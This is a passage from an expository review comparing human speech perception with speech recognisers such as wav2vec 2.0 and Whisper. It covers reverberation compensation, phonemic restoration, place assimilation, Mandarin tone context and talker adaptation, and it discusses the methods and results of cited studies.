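m(X) = log P("stir" | X) − log P("sir" | X)

This would be a misleading score by itself, because a decoder that has read a great deal of text may favour "sir" whatever the sound. The useful quantity is how well the preference separates the two words. For far test words after a given context,

D(context) = average m for recordings of "stir" − average m for recordings of "sir"

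compensation = D(far context) − D(near context)

A constant bias towards "sir" lowers both averages equally, so it doesn't change D, the difference between them. Suppose that after a near context the averages are 1 for "stir" and −1 for "sir", so D is 2. After a far context they are 4 and 0, so D is 4 and the compensation, the increase in D, is 2. Both averages moved towards "stir", as listeners' answers sometimes do, but the words also became easier to tell apart. The simulated ear would have failed this test despite its extra correct answers. The same calculation works for "skur" and "spur", and it can detect an effect even in a recogniser that gets every word right.

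A positive result could still mean that the near context did harm rather than that the far context helped. Nielsen and Dau raised this objection about listeners. Adding a silent context would help to separate the two effects. If D is higher after far speech than after silence, the far speech helped, and if D is lower after near speech than after silence, the near speech did harm. This control is cleaner for recognisers than for people, because listeners can learn about the room from earlier test words, while a recogniser that processes each recording separately keeps nothing from earlier ones.

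A word presented alone in silence poses a different problem, because it may be unlike anything in the training data. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) tested wav2vec 2.0 on Mandarin tones, including syllables without context. Probing classifiers trained on syllables from whole utterances classified the isolated syllables very differently from listeners. A fairer comparison might therefore include faint background noise as a context, as well as complete silence.

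Playing either the reverberation or the speech in the context backwards would show which part of the context matters. Listeners lose most or all of the context's benefit when its reverberation is reversed. A recogniser that still benefited would be responding to something other than the reverberant tails, such as the smoother loudness of distant speech. Listeners still compensate when only the speech is reversed, so a recogniser that failed to do so would, unlike them, need intelligible speech to learn about a room. Whisper's scores with reversed speech would have to be interpreted cautiously, because the supplied text would no longer match the context.

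The Amazon result suggests one more control, in which a different person speaks the context in the same room. If a far context then no longer helped, the recogniser would have been adjusting to the voice and not the room.

If a recogniser passed these tests, an experimenter could check whether it was using the RT60 information that Martel and colleagues found. They predicted RT60 from a weighted sum of the encoder's activity. The experimenter could play a near context, alter the activity for those slices so that the sum indicated a far one, and run the later layers on the altered activity. If the recogniser then became better at separating far "stir" from far "sir", its representation of the room would be affecting how it identified the word.

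## Speech sounds replaced by noise or by silence

Reverberation blurs speech sounds, but a cough or a slammed door can drown one out completely. Listeners often don't notice, and hear the missing sound as clearly as the sounds around it. Psychologists call this illusion phonemic restoration (a phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another). The illusion is strong when noise fills the gap and much weaker when the gap is silent. In the most detailed comparison so far, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper recovered missing sounds better when the gap was silent than when noise filled it. Whether this really reverses the human pattern depends on how the experimenters measured recovery in each case.

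### The missing "s" in "legislatures"

Warren (1970), in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, recorded a sentence about state governors meeting "their respective legislatures". He cut out the first [s] of "legislatures", along with the edges of the neighbouring sounds, and replaced it with a 120-millisecond cough. Of 20 students, 19 reported that no speech sound was missing, and the other identified the wrong sound as missing. Nobody located the cough correctly, and the median error was five speech sounds. Another 20 students heard a tone instead of the cough, and all of them reported that every speech sound was present. Colleagues who knew about the cut still heard the [s].

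When Warren left the gap silent instead of filling it with a cough, listeners noticed it and knew where it was. He reasoned that a cough comes from outside the speech and may be covering part of it, while a silence normally comes from the speaker. Silences also help distinguish words, such as "stir" from "sir", so a listener who filled them in would lose consonants.

Warren and Obusek (1971), in *Speech perception and phonemic restorations*, tested the same sentence on nine groups of 20 students, who each heard it four times. These are the percentages who thought that no speech sound was missing, for four of the groups:

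| What filled the gap | First hearing | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 95 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Loud tone | 100 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Soft buzz | 90 | 80 | 95 | 85 |
| Silence | 65 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Silence does not always prevent restoration, since most people who heard the silent gap for the first time did not realise that a sound was missing. But they improved with repetition, while the groups who heard a cough, tone or buzz did not. Over all four hearings, listeners both located the silent gap and recognised that a sound was missing in 24 of 80 answers, compared with 1 of 560 when a cough, tone or buzz filled the gap. None of the 20 listeners who knew in advance that a cough had replaced part of the sentence could find the right place on the first hearing.

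The restored sound depends on context. Warren describes an experiment in which a cough came just before "ite" in a sentence about what snarling dogs do. Listeners clearly heard either "bite" or "fight".

### What listeners hear and what they guess

When asked whether a sound is missing, a listener who isn't sure may answer "no" because the sentence made sense, without having heard the sound. The psychologist Arthur Samuel (1981) devised a way to separate hearing the sound from guessing that it was there. He added noise to a speech sound in some recordings and replaced the sound with noise in others. Listeners had to say which kind they were hearing. If restoration makes a missing sound seem present, the two kinds should be hard to tell apart.

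The standard measure of how well someone tells them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of "added" recordings that the listener calls "added", and F is the proportion of "replaced" recordings that they wrongly call "added". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one listener answers "added" to 80% of the first kind and 60% of the second, and a more cautious listener does so for 50% and 28%. Both have a d′ of about 0.6, so they hear the difference equally well, and the first is just readier to answer "added". Strong restoration brings d′ close to 0.

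Samuel found more restoration in real words than in pseudowords, which are invented but pronounceable. He also found that restoration depends on how closely the replacement resembles the missing sound. White noise produces the most restoration for consonants such as [s] and [t], a moderate amount for [m], [n], [l] and [r], and the least for vowels. With a pure tone, the order is reversed. Listeners seem to restore a sound when the noise could plausibly have covered it.

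Mattys, Barden and Samuel (2014), in *Extrinsic cognitive load impairs low-level speech perception*, had people do a visual task while they listened. The task made the restoration illusion stronger but did not change the effect of word knowledge. This suggests that hearing less acoustic detail and relying on known words are at least partly separate causes of the illusion.

*Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* (Ishida and Arai, 2016) used the same recordings with 30 native English speakers and 30 Japanese speakers of English. Participants rated how similar the noisy recordings were to the clean originals on a scale from 1 to 8. For words, native speakers' average rating was 6.95 when noise was added to a speech sound and 6.23 when noise replaced it, a difference of 0.72. For pseudowords, the difference was 0.94. The smaller difference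 for words suggests more restoration in words, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.056).

Nearly all of that word advantage came from [l] and [r]. For these sounds the difference between added and replaced was 0.75 in words and 1.16 in pseudowords, while for [m] and [n] it was about 0.7 in both. The Japanese speakers showed no significant word advantage.

### The experiment on wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper

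In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026) tested wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3 on these recordings. They describe the material as 30 words and 30 pseudowords, but their appendix lists 60 of each, as do Ishida and Arai. Each word has a pseudoword partner, such as "molecular" and "jottekular". The target sound comes at or near the start of the last syllable and is [m] in 13 pairs, [n] in 17, [r] in 15 and [l] in 15. Both items in a pair share one recording of the last two syllables, so any difference in how well a recogniser recovers the target must come from how the item begins.

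The experiment had five conditions. One used the clean recording, another covered the target sound with equally strong noise, and a third replaced the target with the same noise. The other two replaced it with silence. The noise was a hiss whose loudness rose and fell with that of the original sound.

The two silent conditions differ because of coarticulation: speakers start moving the tongue and lips towards a sound before the previous one has finished. A vowel before [n], for instance, already has some of the nasal quality of the [n]. The "wide" silence removed most of these traces along with the sound, as the replacement noise did, while the "narrow" silence removed only the sound itself. The fair comparison for the noise is therefore the wide silence.

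Gessinger and colleagues measured recovery with probing classifiers, using a method from *Following the Embedding* (English, Shams and colleagues, 2024). They averaged an encoder layer's activity over the target sound and gave the result to three small networks. The first identified the place of articulation, which is where in the mouth the speaker blocks or narrows the airflow. The second identified the manner, such as nasal, plosive or fricative, and the third identified whether the vocal cords vibrate. For [n], the correct answers are "alveolar" (the ridge behind the teeth), "nasal" and "voiced". They repeated this for all 24 Transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 and all 32 encoder layers of Whisper.

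### Better recovery from silence than from noise

The classifiers did worst in both systems when noise replaced the sound. The table shows how many of the 60 target sounds in each group had the correct place, manner and voicing, counted from the appendix's results for one layer of each encoder where the classifiers worked particularly well:

| Condition | wav2vec 2.0, words | wav2vec 2.0, pseudowords | Whisper, words | Whisper, pseudowords |
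|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added to the sound | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Narrow silence | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |
| Wide silence | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Noise in place of the sound | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The main statistical analysis used every layer, treated the three features separately, and expressed differences as log odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For manner in wav2vec 2.0, the difference between noise and wide silence was −1.47, so the odds after noise were e^−1.47, or about 0.23, times the odds after silence. For example, a classifier that was right 60% of the time after silence (odds of 1.5) would be right about 26% of the time after noise (odds of about 0.34).

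Noise was worse than wide silence for all three features in both systems, multiplying the odds by 0.11 to 0.42. This is probably less certain than the significance tests indicate, because results from dozens of layers for the same recording are not independent. But the difference is also large in the single layers shown in the table.

The encoders seem to have treated whatever replaced the target sound as part of the word, which may explain why noise was so damaging. A listener hears a cough or hiss as a separate event. When noise replaced the target, 74% of the misidentified sounds in wav2vec 2.0 and 56% in Whisper came out as fricatives such as [f] or [s], which are themselves noise made by forcing air through a narrow opening. After wide silence, the most common errors were plosives such as [d] and [t], which begin with a brief closure. These made up 31% of the errors in wav2vec 2.0 and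 41% in Whisper.

Some of the apparent recovery from silence may be due to a bias towards [n]. After wide silence, the classifiers identified all 34 [n] sounds correctly in Whisper, but they also labelled 19 of the 86 other sounds as [n]. Either the encoder or the classifiers could have this bias, because [n] is the most common consonant in conversational English and was frequent in the American recordings used to train the classifiers.

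However, the bias doesn't explain the main result. With [n] excluded, wav2vec 2.0 recovered 28 of 86 sounds from wide silence and 9 from noise. Whisper recovered 15 from silence and none from noise.

For both systems, the classifiers became more accurate from the early layers to the late ones. wav2vec 2.0 had the larger advantage for place and manner in the early layers, and Whisper partly caught up later. The general advantage of wav2vec 2.0 may come from its training, in which it had to identify hidden stretches of speech from their surroundings. A fixed marker replaced each hidden stretch, so the network never had to determine whether a gap contained speech. A silent gap may be closer to that situation than a noisy one. This can't fully explain the reversal, because Whisper also did better with silence and was not trained this way.

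### Help from known words

Across all layers and conditions, the odds of a correct answer in wav2vec 2.0 were about 1.8 times as high in words as in pseudowords for place of articulation and 2.5 times as high for manner. Whisper showed no significant difference for either feature, and neither system showed a significant word advantage for voicing.

Gessinger and colleagues did not test whether words helped more when the sound was missing, but the counts suggest that they did. In the layer shown, wav2vec 2.0 made no errors on clean words or pseudowords. When noise filled the gap, it recovered 21 sounds in words and 7 in pseudowords. It recovered 7 of the 15 missing [l] sounds in words and none in pseudowords, although the last two syllables were the same recording. This is the most human-like result in the experiment, and it partly matches Ishida and Arai's finding that native listeners' word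 advantage was clearest for [l] and [r].

A network might do better on real words than on invented ones only because it has learned which sounds tend to follow each other. "Jottekular", for example, starts with a less familiar sequence of sounds than "molecular". *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) describes an attempt to separate this explanation from knowledge of words. The experimenters removed from the network's activity whatever they could predict from single speech sounds or sequences of up to three. The later layers of wav2vec 2.0 still held information that identified words, so word knowledge is a plausible source of the advantage. However, the experimenters did not test longer sequences or missing sounds.

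Gessinger and colleagues suggest that Whisper shows no word advantage because it learned to write text in fragments of words. Many of these fragments could also occur in pseudowords, so the difference between words and pseudowords may affect Whisper less. But the decoder outputs these fragments, and they affect the encoder only indirectly, through training.

The other possibility is that Whisper's knowledge of words lies mostly in the decoder. Gessinger and colleagues cite a study by Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) on French words that sound alike. The information needed to choose the right spelling was in the middle encoder layers of wav2vec 2.0, but in Whisper it was in the decoder and its connections to the encoder. If the same is true for English words, the classifiers were applied to the wrong part of Whisper. Likening Whisper to Ishida and Arai's Japanese listeners because neither showed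 a word advantage would then be misleading.

### Is the human pattern really reversed?

In the experiment, information about a missing sound was easier to extract from the encoders when silence replaced the sound than when noise did. This is not quite the opposite of what Warren found, because his listeners had a different task. They reported whether a sound seemed to be missing, and they could notice a silent gap and still know that the word was "legislatures". The classifiers had to identify the features of the missing sound, which listeners might also do well with silence in its place.

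In a direct comparison, people would try to name the missing consonant in "abdomi_al", with noise in the gap for some and silence for others. Gessinger and colleagues tested no listeners, and Ishida and Arai had no silent condition. Listeners follow regularly interrupted sentences better when noise fills the gaps, which is indirect evidence that noise would help here too. But those sentences have many gaps, and the finding may not apply to one missing consonant in an isolated word.

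The classifiers also could assign only one manner to each target. A listener who restores the [s] in "legislatures" hears both the [s] and the cough. Gong and colleagues showed that Whisper's encoder also keeps information about background sounds, so it could represent a hiss and a likely [n] at the same time. The classifier might then output "fricative" because the hiss was stronger.

The results with added noise count against this explanation, although they don't rule it out. When noise as strong as the speech sound was added to it, the classifiers still identified 54 of the 60 sounds in words from Whisper's activity. When noise replaced the sound, they identified only 5 out of 60. The two results should have been similar if Whisper's encoder had filled in missing sounds so completely that they resembled real sounds under noise. Any restoration in the encoder must have been weak, or in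 a form that these classifiers could not read.

This comparison between added and replacement noise is also the part of the experiment closest to Samuel's method. Both encoders represented the two conditions very differently. Listeners can tell them apart too, at least in these recordings, so the difference alone doesn't distinguish recognisers from people. The results can't show whether the difference is larger for recognisers or for listeners, because one set consists of correct classifications and the other of similarity ratings.

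The choice of sounds also matters. All four targets were voiced and none resembled a hiss. If the missing sound had been [s], a classifier that classified the noise as a fricative would have got the manner right without any restoration. Similarly, silence in place of a [t] might produce the right answer because it resembles the closure of a [t]. Gessinger and colleagues propose testing such sounds, which could well change the ranking of noise and silence. Accuracy alone would not then show whether the classifier had restored the sound or the replacement merely resembled it.

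### Encoders and transcripts

A probing classifier can find information that the recogniser never uses, and it can also miss information that the recogniser does use if the classifier was not trained on the form that information takes. Here, the classifiers were trained on ordinary American speech and then applied to activity produced by British speech with sounds removed. Whisper might therefore still write "abdominal" even when the classifiers do not find an [n].

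Whisper's decoder would have a good chance of getting that word right. It has evidence for "abdomi" before the gap, few English words begin that way, and it also attends to the sound after the gap. Leaving out the decoder could therefore greatly underestimate how well the whole system copes with a missing sound.

Samuel's method is designed to separate hearing a sound from working out afterwards that it must have been there. Gessinger and colleagues compare the second process to a recogniser's decoder or language model. On that view, a transcript reflects both processes, and the encoder is the better place to look for something like the phonemic restoration illusion. The analogy is loose, since nobody knows whether the boundary between encoder and decoder corresponds to any boundary in human hearing.

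Whisper's decoder can also produce words that nobody spoke. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that this often happened when environmental sounds were added before or after the speech in recordings that Whisper had previously transcribed correctly. A word produced this way may sometimes happen to be the right one, so a correct transcript of a word with a noisy gap would be weak evidence of restoration.

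### Other tests of restoration

Most of the other evidence also comes from inside the networks. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, studied sounds that speakers naturally leave out. Speakers of African American English, like many other English speakers, often drop the last consonant in words such as "test" and "hand". Mojarad and Tang trained classifiers on each layer of small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, some to detect whether a consonant was missing and others to identify the missing consonant.

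In such words, the sound before the missing consonant often narrows down what the consonant could be, since at the end of an English syllable [s] can be followed by [t] but not by [d]. The speaker also moves straight on to the next word, so nothing unusual fills the gap. The experiment therefore cannot show whether noise helps or hinders recovery of the missing sound.

*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports a measurement more like Samuel's, made on the networks HuBERT and WavLM. Like wav2vec 2.0, both learned by filling in hidden stretches of speech. The experimenters compared each layer's activity for the original speech with its activity when part of the speech was hidden. Over the hidden part, the two became more similar with each successive layer, so the networks were reconstructing something like the missing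 speech. The measurement did not depend on a classifier choosing a label.

The same comparison could bring the recogniser experiment much closer to the human one. An experimenter would measure how similar a layer's activity is when noise is added to a speech sound and when the same noise replaces it. If the encoder restores sounds as listeners do, the activity in the two cases should become more alike in later layers, and more so in words than in pseudowords. The experiment would need a control with different sounds under the same noise, because activity could also become more alike if the network was losing detail.

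Transcripts of missing speech are rarer. *Read My Lips* (2026) describes a system that repairs damaged recordings using video of the speaker's face, and uses Whisper to check the result. Its examples include silent gaps of two and ten words, where using only the sound or only the lips led to wrong words. These examples were selected and have whole words missing, so we can learn little from them about single speech sounds. No published experiment seems to have repeated Warren's comparison, replacing a single speech sound with noise or silence, and scored what a recogniser wrote.

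Such an experiment would need words that the decoder can't complete from the remaining letters. Samuel used items such as "_egion", which could be "legion" or "region". If the experimenter removed the [l] or [r] but left its traces in the following vowel, a recogniser could do better than chance only by using those traces or the rest of the sentence. Varying the sentence would separate the effects of these two cues, and comparing noise with silence in the gap would show which makes the cues easier to use. Listeners could type their answers to the same recordings, so their results and the recogniser's would measure the same thing.

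## The influence of neighbouring sounds, words and earlier speech

Speakers pronounce a consonant differently depending on the sound that follows it, and every speaker has an accent. Listeners compensate for these differences much as they compensate for a room's reverberation. In experiments, the speech model wav2vec 2.0 used neighbouring sounds in a similar way, but unlike listeners, it did not use the meaning of an earlier sentence. Recognisers can also adapt to a new talker, although further training can make them worse at recognising sounds they had already learned.

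### "Clean pan" and "cleam pan"

A speaker makes the [n] in "clean" by pressing the tongue against the ridge behind the teeth, and the [p] in "pan" by closing the lips. In "clean pan", people often close their lips early, so the [n] comes out as [m] and the phrase sounds like "cleam pan". Linguists call this place assimilation, because the consonant takes on its neighbour's place of articulation. In English it affects [t], [d] and [n] before consonants made with the lips or the back of the tongue, so "great cruise" can become "greak cruise".

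Listeners usually hear "clean" in "cleam pan" and don't notice the [m]. Experiments show that the next sound matters, which it shouldn't if listeners simply choose the nearest real word. If they instead know which sounds cause the change, they should recover the [n] in "cleam pan" but not in "cleam spoon", because an [s] gives the speaker no reason to close the lips. The psychologists Gareth Gaskell and William Marslen-Wilson found that people responded faster in a word recognition task after "wickeb prank" than after "wickeb game", since only the [p] explains why "wicked" ends in [b].

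Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, played recordings from an earlier listening experiment to wav2vec 2.0. The recordings contained 16 words, each in three sentences such as "Please Sarah, can you hand me a cleam pan?" The speaker had deliberately pronounced the altered consonant in full. Pouw and colleagues published the transcripts, which give these counts:

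| Condition | Example | Transcripts with the original consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Viable: the next sound explains the change | cleam pan | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Unviable: the next sound does not explain it | cleam spoon | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Control: no change | clean fork | 47 of 48 (98%) |

The three sentences for each word usually gave similar results, so it is safer to compare the 16 words than the individual sentences. wav2vec 2.0 recovered the consonant more often in the viable context for eight words and equally often in both contexts for the other eight. It always recovered the consonant in "clean", "own" and "green", and never in "tan", "sad" or "plain". For the remaining ten words, it recovered the consonant in 27 of 30 viable sentences and 10 of 30 unviable ones.

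In the original experiment, 26 American listeners heard "clean" by itself, then a sentence, and pressed a button to report whether the word was in the sentence. Like wav2vec 2.0, they were more likely to accept the altered word in the viable context. Overall, wav2vec 2.0 compensated more often than the listeners did, but this difference is hard to interpret because the listeners had just heard a clear "clean", which would have made the [m] easier to notice. The recogniser only had to transcribe the sentence.

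The effect of context might arise because the viable word pairs were more frequent in the training data. Pouw and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.40) between a pair's frequency and the probability that wav2vec 2.0 gave to the original consonant. But the model always recovered "mad brother", which never occurred in the transcribed training speech, and wrote "greak match" in two of three sentences, although "great match" occurred 40 times.

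### Why wav2vec 2.0 also corrects "cleam spoon"

Wav2vec 2.0 wrote "clean spoon", which a recogniser that used only the next sound would not have done. One likely reason is its knowledge of words. Even when it missed the intended word, it sometimes wrote another real one, such as "wept pants" for "wep pants" (from "wet pants") and "playing" for "plaing" (from "plain").

The sound of the altered consonant may also have helped wav2vec 2.0. *Modelling Perceptual Effects of Phonology with ASR Systems*, by Jiang, Dunbar and colleagues (2020), tested older hidden Markov recognisers on assimilation in English and French. Some recovered the original consonant even when the next sound did not explain the change. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the altered consonants kept faint traces of the originals, which the recognisers used but listeners did not. A speaker who means "clean" and tries to say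 "cleam" might well leave such traces, and wav2vec 2.0 might have picked them up.

The older recognisers also compensated more for changes in place of articulation when trained on English, and more for changes in voicing when trained on French, as English and French listeners do. French speakers more often change voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), as when the [b] of "robe" becomes [p] in "robe sale" (dirty dress). The recognisers that best matched listeners modelled how sounds vary with their neighbours and which sounds tend to follow each other, but had no list of words.

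Pouw and colleagues then used pairs in which the altered word is also real, so that word knowledge would not help. "A quick rum picks you up" could contain an assimilated "run" or simply "rum", while "a quick rum does you good" can only contain "rum", because a [d] does not turn [n] into [m]. wav2vec 2.0 still recovered the original consonant somewhat more often where assimilation was possible, but much less often overall than with non-words such as "cleam", which fits the idea that it had been correcting non-words. However, a speaker reading the real word "rum" may also leave fewer traces of an [n], and a different person made the new recordings.

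### The meaning of the sentence before

Listeners can use meaning to choose between "run" and "rum". In an experiment by Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, people heard a sentence and then decided whether a string of letters on a screen was a word. A faster response to "run" suggests that they had been considering that word. When an earlier sentence recommended starting the day with a burst of activity, the "rum" in "rum picks" sped up responses to "run" by 20 milliseconds, but the "rum" in "rum does" made no difference. The listeners therefore used the meaning of the earlier sentence only when the next sound allowed "rum" to be heard as "run".

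Pouw and colleagues played wav2vec 2.0 the same kinds of sentence after silence, after a sentence that made "run" likely and after an unrelated sentence. It recovered the original consonant equally often in all three cases. A transcript shows only the network's final output, so they also compared the probability it gave to the original consonant. This averaged 0.14 after the helpful sentence and 0.17 after silence, which again showed no sign of an effect.

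This is compatible with Robertson and colleagues' finding that a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0 uses textual context. They measured predictability in general, including from words in the same sentence, while this test depended on the meaning of the previous sentence. wav2vec 2.0 would gain little from learning such distant connections, because the nearby sound is usually enough to identify the next letter. More surprisingly, Whisper did not use the previous sentence either, though its decoder is a kind of language model. In a brief test, it compensated more often than wav2vec 2.0 whether or not the previous sentence was helpful.

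### From [m] to [n] inside the network

Pouw and colleagues trained probing classifiers to tell [n] from [m] in ordinary speech, then applied them to each of wav2vec 2.0's 12 Transformer layers to find out where the model recovers the [n]. When the transcript had the original [n], the classifiers identified the sound as [m] in the early and middle layers and as [n] only in the last few. When the transcript had "m", they identified it as [m] in every layer. The late appearance of [n] counts against strong acoustic traces of it, which should have been detectable in earlier layers, but the classifiers could have missed weak ones.

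Pouw and colleagues also altered the activity of wav2vec 2.0 to test which information it was using. The network transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" unchanged. While it processed "thim leaflet", they replaced parts of its activity with the corresponding parts from "thim packet" and checked whether the "m" became an "n".

Each Transformer layer has attention heads, which carry information between moments of the recording, and a small network that processes each moment separately. Replacing the output of one of these small networks in layers 1 to 5 only during the [l] of "leaflet" was enough to turn "thim" into "thin". Replacing it during the whole word had no larger effect. The network was therefore using the next consonant rather than the identity of the next word.

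In layers 6 to 12, replacements worked only over "thim", so the information about the next consonant must have reached that word by then. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, seemed to carry it there. The small networks showed the same pattern with other phrases, but the important attention heads varied. The experiment covers only a few phrases that already showed the effect, but it gives stronger evidence about how the context works than a classifier could.

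### Permitted sequences of sounds

Besides changing a sound the speaker intended, as in assimilation, neighbouring sounds can influence what listeners hear because some sequences never occur in their language. As the first section described, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema found such a bias in wav2vec 2.0. In a series of sounds from "l" to "r", the model switched to "r" earlier after a "t" than after an "s".

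To find where this bias begins, they compared the network's activity for each ambiguous sound with its activity for the clear "l" and "r" at the two ends of the series:

similarity to "r" = 1 − distance to "r" / (distance to "r" + distance to "l")

A sound at a distance of 0.1 from the clear "r" and 0.3 from the clear "l" has a similarity to "r" of 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. At the first Transformer layer, similarity to "r" was about the same after "t" as after "s". A difference appeared around the fourth layer and remained through the last. It tended to be greatest for the most ambiguous sounds, as it is for human listeners.

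The network was the same version of wav2vec 2.0 that Pouw and colleagues used. In their example, information about the next consonant moved in layers 4 and 5. Although the methods were very different, both results suggest that neighbouring sounds begin to matter at about this depth.

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema found a weaker version of the bias from the fourth or fifth layer of wav2vec 2.0 onward, before the network had been trained on any transcripts. It must therefore have learned which sounds go together by filling in hidden stretches of audio. Self-supervised training alone may produce human-like context effects in general.

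### Tones in Mandarin

An experiment on Mandarin suggests that this is not true of every context effect. Mandarin distinguishes words by pitch. The syllable "ba" means "eight" with a high, level pitch (Tone 1), "to take" with a low, falling pitch (Tone 3) and "father" with a pitch that starts high and falls (Tone 4). Speakers can't change pitch instantly, so a Tone 3 after a high tone starts higher than usual and resembles a Tone 4. A Tone 4 after another Tone 4 starts lower than usual and resembles a Tone 3.

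Listeners allow for the preceding tone. They tend to hear an ambiguous syllable as Tone 3 after a tone that ends high and as Tone 4 after one that ends low. When they hear the syllable alone, their answers fall in between.

Kirby and colleagues made about 13,700 series of syllables running from Tone 4 to Tone 3, using recordings of 40 speakers. They tested a wav2vec 2.0 network trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts and a version fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts. Using the same similarity measure as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, they found no compensation in any layer of the self-supervised network. The fine-tuned network showed small shifts in its later layers, but they did not follow the human pattern. A preceding Tone 1 moved ambiguous syllables towards Tone 3, as it does for listeners, but a preceding Tone 2, which also ends high, had about the same effect as a preceding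 Tone 4.

The difference from the "l" and "r" result may come from the sounds themselves. Kirby and colleagues point out that pitch also depends on the speaker's voice, the intonation of the sentence and the neighbouring consonants. An unusually high Tone 3 in a network's input could therefore have many causes besides the previous tone.

The two experiments also tested different kinds of knowledge. In English, "tl" hardly ever begins a syllable, so a network can acquire the bias by learning which sounds follow which. In Mandarin, Tone 3 can follow Tone 1, and the listener has to work out how much the first tone has changed the second. A network could predict sequences well but be poor at judging that change. The Mandarin result therefore limits how far the English one generalises, but doesn't contradict it.

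The measure may also have missed some compensation. It compares each ambiguous syllable with the two ends of its series in the same context. If a preceding Tone 1 shifted the network's activity by the same amount for every syllable in the series, the distances between them would hardly change, and the measure would miss the shift. Kirby and colleagues' probing classifiers applied the same standard in every context and found some shifts in the expected direction, even in the self-supervised network. The match with listeners was closest in the eighth layer of the fine-tuned network.

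Kirby and colleagues attribute the classifiers' success to their training on labelled examples of each tone. On this account, the self-supervised network contained the information needed for compensation but had not organised its activity around it. They conclude that some context effects may need training with explicit categories, such as those that transcripts provide. For people the question is still open, since even Japanese quail, which have not been taught any words, show a similar effect with speech sounds.

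### Two ways to adapt to a talker

A listener who meets someone with an unfamiliar accent has to learn how that person's sounds differ. According to *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure*, native English listeners respond significantly faster and more accurately to a Spanish or Mandarin accent after hearing as few as 18 sentences.

A recogniser's output depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers set during training. Engineers can therefore adapt it to a talker in two ways. They can train it further on the talker's speech, which changes the weights, and the changes last until more training alters them. Or they can put examples of the talker's speech into the input, before the recording to be transcribed. The weights then stay the same, and the examples affect the output only while they are in the input.

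### Changing the weights

Psychologists study adaptation by giving listeners a sound halfway between two consonants. In one Dutch experiment, some people heard a sound between [l] and [r] at the end of words such as "appel" (apple), where only [l] makes a word. Others heard the same sound in words such as "wekker" (alarm clock), where only [r] makes a word. Afterwards, the "wekker" group was more likely to identify ambiguous sounds as [r].

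Scharenborg, Tiesmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, used the same recordings to retrain a network that identifies speech sounds. The network had already learned from 64 hours of Dutch. One version then trained on 200 normal words. In the other two, the ambiguous sound replaced every final [l] or every final [r], with the label of the sound it replaced. These are the percentages of each sound that the three versions identified as [l] or [r]:

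| Sound and answer | Retrained on normal words | Ambiguous sound labelled [l] | Ambiguous sound labelled [r] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sound, identified as [l] | 47 | 82 | 0 |
| Ambiguous sound, identified as [r] | 9 | 0 | 89 |
| Normal [l], identified as [l] | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Normal [r], identified as [r] | 95 | 88 | 73 |

The retrained versions learned the new labels, as expected, since the test used the training recordings. However, the version that learned to call the ambiguous sound [l] could no longer recognise a normal [l] and usually identified it as the vowel [o]. Human listeners don't lose the ability to recognise the normal sounds of their language after hearing 40 oddly pronounced words.

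Scharenborg and colleagues also argue that retraining changed how the network represents the sounds, not only its final decision. The evidence is clear for [r]. In the output layer, the ambiguous sound was 2.3 times as far from [l] as from [r], while the two distances were nearly equal in the version retrained on normal words. The evidence is much weaker for [l], because the ambiguous sound ended up no closer to [l] than it was in that version.

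In *The Time-Course of Phoneme Category Adaptation in Deep Neural Networks*, Ni, Hasegawa-Johnson and Scharenborg (2019) repeated the experiment with new words for each test. They added the retraining words in groups of about 20, with four ambiguous sounds in each group. The first group produced most of the adaptation. When the ambiguous sounds were labelled [r], the network identified more than 85% of new ambiguous sounds as [r], about 10 percentage points more than after retraining on normal words. When they were labelled [l], four examples raised the proportion identified as [l] from zero to about half. The network again became worse at recognising a normal [l], and its recognition declined further with more examples.

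Listeners need 10 to 15 examples to adapt, but this doesn't mean that the network learns faster, because Ni and colleagues trained it on each set of words 30 times and chose how much each pass could change the weights. They acknowledge that this has no obvious equivalent for a person. The network was also given the correct labels, whereas listeners had to work out the intended sound from the word.

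### Learning from its own transcripts

*Linguistic feedback supports rapid adaptation to acoustically degraded speech* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a recogniser could adapt without being given the answers. Listeners and a recogniser each received 10 clear Mandarin sentences and then 20 distorted ones. The distorted speech was reduced to bands of noise, played faster, or cut into short segments that were each reversed. Each distortion had an easier and a harder version, and a separate group of 30 people heard each version.

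After each sentence, the recogniser trained on its own transcript as if it were correct. If it gets most of a sentence right, it can learn from the correct words how the distorted sounds correspond to speech, and listeners might do something similar. The table gives the percentage of characters correct at the first and last distorted sentences, calculated from the curves that Sun and colleagues fitted to the results. The last column is for a version that trained on correct transcripts.

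| Distortion | Listeners | Recogniser, own transcripts | Recogniser, correct transcripts, last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bands of noise | 60 to 90 | 89 to 96 | 95 |
| Four bands of noise | 2 to 51 | 11 to 74 | 78 |
| 2.5 times normal speed | 68 to 89 | 79 to 92 | 92 |
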